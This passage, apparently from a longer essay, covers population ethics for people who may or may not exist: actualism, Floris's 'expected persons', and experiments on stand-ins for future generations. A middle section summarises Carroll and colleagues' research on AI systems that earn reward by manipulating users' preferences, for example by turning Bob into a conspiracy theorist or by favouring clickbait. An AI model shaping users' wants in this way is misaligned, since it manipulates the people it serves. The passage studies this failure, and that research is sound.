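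Yudkowsky also wants to protect people from decisions they will regret. If humanity would predictably be horrified later, the AI should change course now. But the AI's actions now help determine who will be alive later and what will horrify them. In 2004 he was still looking for a way to order the steps without an infinite regress. The planner faced a similar circle when she tried to announce how many families would move to the town. There may also be several self-consistent answers, as there were for the bank's depositors, and Yudkowsky doesn't mind which one comes about as long as people have good lives.

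### People who will actually exist

If the list includes everyone who ever actually exists, future people don't have to rely on the sympathy of the living to count. This view, called moral actualism, leaves out only merely possible people, who could have existed but never will. At most one of Ada and Dov will ever exist, so they can't both be on the list.

Actualism seems to explain a common intuition about having children. Spencer (2021), in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, illustrates the intuition with two cases. In one, we can create Joy, who would have a happy life, or nobody. In the other, we can create Misery, who would have a miserable life, or nobody. Not creating Joy seems permissible, but not creating Misery seems obligatory. Thornley describes a natural explanation, that Misery could complain if we created her, but if we don't create Joy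 there is nobody to complain. He finds this appealing but incomplete, because it leaves open what we should do when we could create more than one person.

The trouble is that who actually exists depends on what we do. Suppose we judge every option, chosen or not, by the interests of the people who actually exist. The philosopher Caspar Hare calls this strong actualism. Suppose also that a miserable life is worse for the person who lives it than not existing, which Spencer accepts and Mogensen would deny. The results for Misery are:

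| | If we create Misery | If we don't create Misery |
|---|---|---|
| Creating her is | wrong, because it is worse for her | permissible, because it is worse for nobody who exists |
| Not creating her is | obligatory | permissible |

So creating Misery is permissible only if we don't do it, which Spencer calls elusive permission. Not creating Joy has the opposite property, which he calls attractive permission. Not creating her is permissible if we don't create her, but if we do, she exists and creating her was better for her, so not creating her would have been wrong.

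Attractive permission can leave a planner without guidance. Suppose she knows that the wells would hold if she built the town and that the harvests would be good if she didn't. If she builds, Ada, Ben and Cleo are the actual people, and building is better for them. If she leaves the land to the farmers, Dov and Eve are the actual people, and leaving it is better for them. Whatever she does will turn out to have been right, and before she decides there is no fact about who counts to guide her choice.

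Elusive permission is a worse problem for strong actualism. In another of Spencer's cases, we have to create either Misery or Moremisery, whose life would be even more miserable. If we create Misery, she is the only one of the two who exists, and it would have been better for her if we had created Moremisery, so strong actualism implies that we ought to have done that. If we create Moremisery, it implies that we ought to have created Misery. Spencer is unsure whether both options are wrong or whether we should create Misery, but he thinks it is clearly false that we should have created Moremisery.

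Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, rejects actualism partly because it violates normative invariance, the principle that an act's moral status doesn't depend on whether anyone performs it. Bykvist (2007), in *Violations of Normative Invariance*, argues that violating this principle isn't paradoxical in itself. Spencer takes a position between them, which he calls stable actualism. He accepts attractive permission but rejects elusive permission, so an option that would be wrong if we chose it is wrong whether we choose it or not. Creating Misery is then always wrong, while not creating Joy is permissible if we don't create her.

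He supports the distinction by considering how each choice looks afterwards. If we create Joy, we should be glad that we did, but if we don't, we have nothing to regret. Creating Misery looks like a bad choice whether we do it or not.

The same patterns occur in decision theory. For a causal decision theorist who has an appointment with Death, each city looks acceptable only until he chooses it. The ratifiability test excludes such choices much as Spencer excludes the creation of Misery. In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2016), Hare and Brian Hedden argue against all theories on which what you ought to do sometimes depends on what you believe you will do.

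One could also judge each option by the interests of the people who would exist if we chose it. Bax defends this version in *What is Moral Actualism*. Hare calls it weak actualism and Bykvist calls it "ratificationism". What we actually do no longer matters, because each option has a fixed group of people. Creating Misery is wrong and not creating Joy is permissible, as most people think. But different options are now judged by different people's interests. Building the town is best for the settlers and leaving the land is best for the farmers, so both are permissible and the planner still can't compare them. If we must create either Misery or Moremisery, both options are wrong.

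Hare's own solution is that what matters is sometimes what would have happened to whoever would have been in your position, even if that person never exists. For example, someone who grows up in a valley without water could compare her life with that of the person who would have lived in the same house if the water had lasted. This explains what is wrong with using up the water, even though different people would have been born if it had been saved. But the judgment then depends on people who never live, which actualism was supposed to avoid.

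More recently, *The Parent Trap* has argued that none of the choice-dependent theories, including Hare's and Spencer's, really captures the intuition about Joy and Misery. In one case from Gustafsson (2024), utilitarianism restricted to the actual population recommends choices that are worse for everyone whose interests matter than the opposite choices would be. In another, the total and average versions recommend a choice that is worse for everyone, not just for those whose interests matter. This is a serious objection, because a rule that counts only some people should at least be good for those people.

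Chappell (2021), in *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret*, prefers a more modest departure from counting everyone. On his view, we have some reason to create happy people, but we may give extra weight to people who will exist whatever we decide. That group is the same whichever option we choose, so choosing an option can't change whether it is right or wrong.

The group does change over time, however. Suppose people who will exist anyway count double. Before deciding whether to found the town, the planner considers whether its settlers should later get some of the farmers' water. The farmers would lose 3 and the settlers would gain 5. The farmers' loss counts as 6 and the settlers' gain only as 5, so she plans to let the farmers keep the water. Once the settlers have been born, they will exist whatever she does with the water, so their gain counts as 10. She then prefers to give the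 water to the settlers, although she has learned nothing new about anyone's needs. If the farmers foresee this, they may oppose founding the town, which would be an anticipatory effect of the extra weight.

### People likely to exist

The planner doesn't know who will exist, so she might instead count everyone whose existence is likely enough. Floris (2026) defends such a view in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*. He asks what we owe to particular people rather than which outcome would be best, and argues that people in the distant future have rights against us now because they are "expected persons", meaning persons who are sufficiently likely to exist.

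Floris gives the example of a generation that could limit the worst effects of climate change for people two thousand years from now, but instead spends the money on trivial benefits for itself. A century later, another generation solves the problem, so nobody in the distant future suffers. Floris argues that the first generation still wronged those people, because it didn't consider their claims when it decided. On his view, unlike actualism, our duties don't depend on how the future turns out. Even if the distant people never come to exist, we still had duties to them, just as we can have duties to the dead.

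He argues that we care about someone who may become a person only because we care about persons, and concludes that living persons have a higher status than expected ones. If a living person and a future person have equally weighty interests at stake, the living person has priority. So a generation may feed its own malnourished people rather than prevent an equally serious harm in the distant future. But a future person's vital interest can outweigh a living person's trivial one, as in the climate example.

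On Floris's view, people gain full status when they come into existence, so the planner's priorities shift here too. If she will have to ration medicine in fifty years between people alive today and people born between now and then, she should plan now to favour the first group. When the time comes, both groups will have equal status, and she will have no such reason to follow her plan.

What counts as a sufficient probability matters a great deal. Floris leaves open whether all expected persons above some threshold have equal status, or whether status rises gradually with probability. Suppose there is a threshold at 10%, and a new road would raise the chance that a thousand people will live in an empty valley from 9% to 11%. Building the road would then give all of them claims on the planner that they otherwise lack. If she finds those claims inconvenient, she has a reason not to build the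 road, or to make the valley a little less attractive. The settlers may also lose their claims if she comes to expect that the next council will forbid settlement, because the probability that they will live there may then fall below the threshold.

The result also depends on how the planner describes people. Any particular person who might live in the valley in two thousand years has almost no chance of existing. Floris therefore follows the philosopher Rahul Kumar, who argues that we can owe something to a person of a certain kind, whoever that person turns out to be. But the planner can define the kinds narrowly or broadly. If settlers are certain to move to one of twenty valleys, and each valley is equally likely, the future inhabitants of any one valley have only a 5% chance of existing. The settlers therefore reach the threshold only if the planner treats them all as one kind, rather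 than as a separate kind for each valley.

A gradual scale avoids the sudden jump at 10%. However, if the planner weights people's interests by their probability of existing, she is calculating the expected total again, and the list is as long as before. To shorten it she has to set a cutoff, and people near the cutoff will gain or lose their claims because of small changes in other people's plans.

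### Preferences that the decision creates

Even when it is clear who counts, what they want may be unclear because the decision can change their preferences. Pettigrew's Aneri faced this problem when she considered joining the police. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies it in AI systems that learn to satisfy their users.

In their main example, an AI system can repeatedly show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and values the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him a theory at each of three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that tries to satisfy the preferences Bob has at each moment will convert him. The original Bob would want the system never to show him the theories,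 even if he later became a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system. They differ mainly in which preferences the system uses to judge what happens:

| Objective | Preferences used | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
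| Final | Those the person has at the end | The system has even more freedom to change people |
| Initial | Those the person has at the start | The system may hold people to wishes they have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time | Those of each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often the system can only do nothing |
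| Myopic | Those of the present moment, looking one step ahead | The system misses later harm and is less capable |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often the system can only do nothing |

The paper places Yudkowsky's proposal under "privileged". The last objective is the paper's own. It allows a policy only if the policy is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the allowed policies, the system must choose one that can't be improved under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another. In Bob's case, any policy involving conspiracy theories is worse than inaction under his original preferences, so the system does nothing.

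A system that uses only people's initial preferences can still have reason to influence them, as another example, adapted from Parfit, shows. Derek longs to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. A system that relies on his initial preferences will push him into writing poetry and keep him there, even though the outcome has a value of −10 per step for the poet he has become. Bob's conversion and Derek's career resemble the two kinds of permission that Spencer distinguishes. Bob approves of his conversion once he has converted, while Derek approves of becoming a poet only if he hasn't become one.

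Limiting how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem in general either. A longer horizon gives it more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from doing so. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases with two sets of preferences and one irreversible change between them. They prove that if people would be more satisfied on average after the change, a system that counts satisfaction at each moment will bring the change about once its horizon is long enough. But a short horizon can make the system ignore later harm. For example, misleading headlines get more clicks today but make readers lose trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead always chooses them.

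Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either leads to influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. Their examples are deliberately small, and they show that an objective can fail but not how often it would fail in practice. The objectives fail even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows everyone's preferences and how its actions would change them, so better knowledge alone wouldn't solve the problem.

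We can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable, because a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem good. Suppose Bob is a child who dislikes piano lessons and will come to love them. Most people would then give his original preferences less weight. A planner who founds a town faces the same problem, because growing up there will shape what its inhabitants want. Judging the town by their preferences gives her a reason to raise people who are content with little, but if she judges it by her own, she may build a town that they dislike. Giving every possible set of preferences a veto would again count people who may never exist, and would usually stop her from building anything.

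*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024), a follow-up about groups, points out that an AI system could also change a society's preferences by affecting its demographics. A group that agrees is easier to satisfy, so the system might gain by making people more alike. The paper suggests that a system could serve different people's values at different times and so be fair over a longer period. In its example, an assistant books dinners for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, the assistant counts how many times each friend has had a favourite kind of restaurant and multiplies the counts. If each friend has had two, the product is 32. If one has had six and the others one each, it is 6, and if anyone has had none, it is 0.

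This score rewards taking turns, but it works only for a fixed group. If the assistant could replace a friend who likes expensive sushi with one who likes pizza, the score would give it a reason to do so.

### Stand-ins for future people

A society can ask someone alive to speak for future people instead of adding them to a formula. Kamijo and colleagues tested this in the laboratory in *Negotiating with the Future* (2017). Groups of three, each representing a generation, took turns choosing between two payments, the larger of which left less for later groups. In some groups, the experimenters asked one member to negotiate on behalf of later generations. Of the groups with such a member, 60% chose the smaller, sustainable payment, compared with 28% of the other groups.

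The stand-in knew no more about later groups than the other members did and could not bind them, so the result suggests that people ignore the future partly because nobody mentions it. A stand-in makes a group more likely to consider its successors, but what the stand-in says on their behalf is still a present person's guess.

*Cooperating with the Future* (Hauser and colleagues, 2014) tested voting instead. Five people shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next five people. Otherwise all later groups got nothing. When everyone decided separately, groups almost always destroyed the pool, mainly because a minority took far more than their share. If one person takes 20, the other four can take only 7.5 each on average without destroying the pool.

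When the five voted and everyone received the median amount, the pool consistently survived. Voting let the majority restrain the few, and it reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did. Voting did not work when some players were free to ignore the result. Camerer and colleagues replicated the finding in 2018, in a project that repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*.

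The vote protected later groups because most of the players wanted to leave them something. With a selfish majority, the median vote would have emptied the pool, which is the same weakness Yudkowsky saw in relying on the wishes of the living. Both games also simplify the problem by fixing the number of players in each later generation. If the planner appointed a stand-in before deciding about the town, that person would first have to choose whether to represent Ada or Dov.
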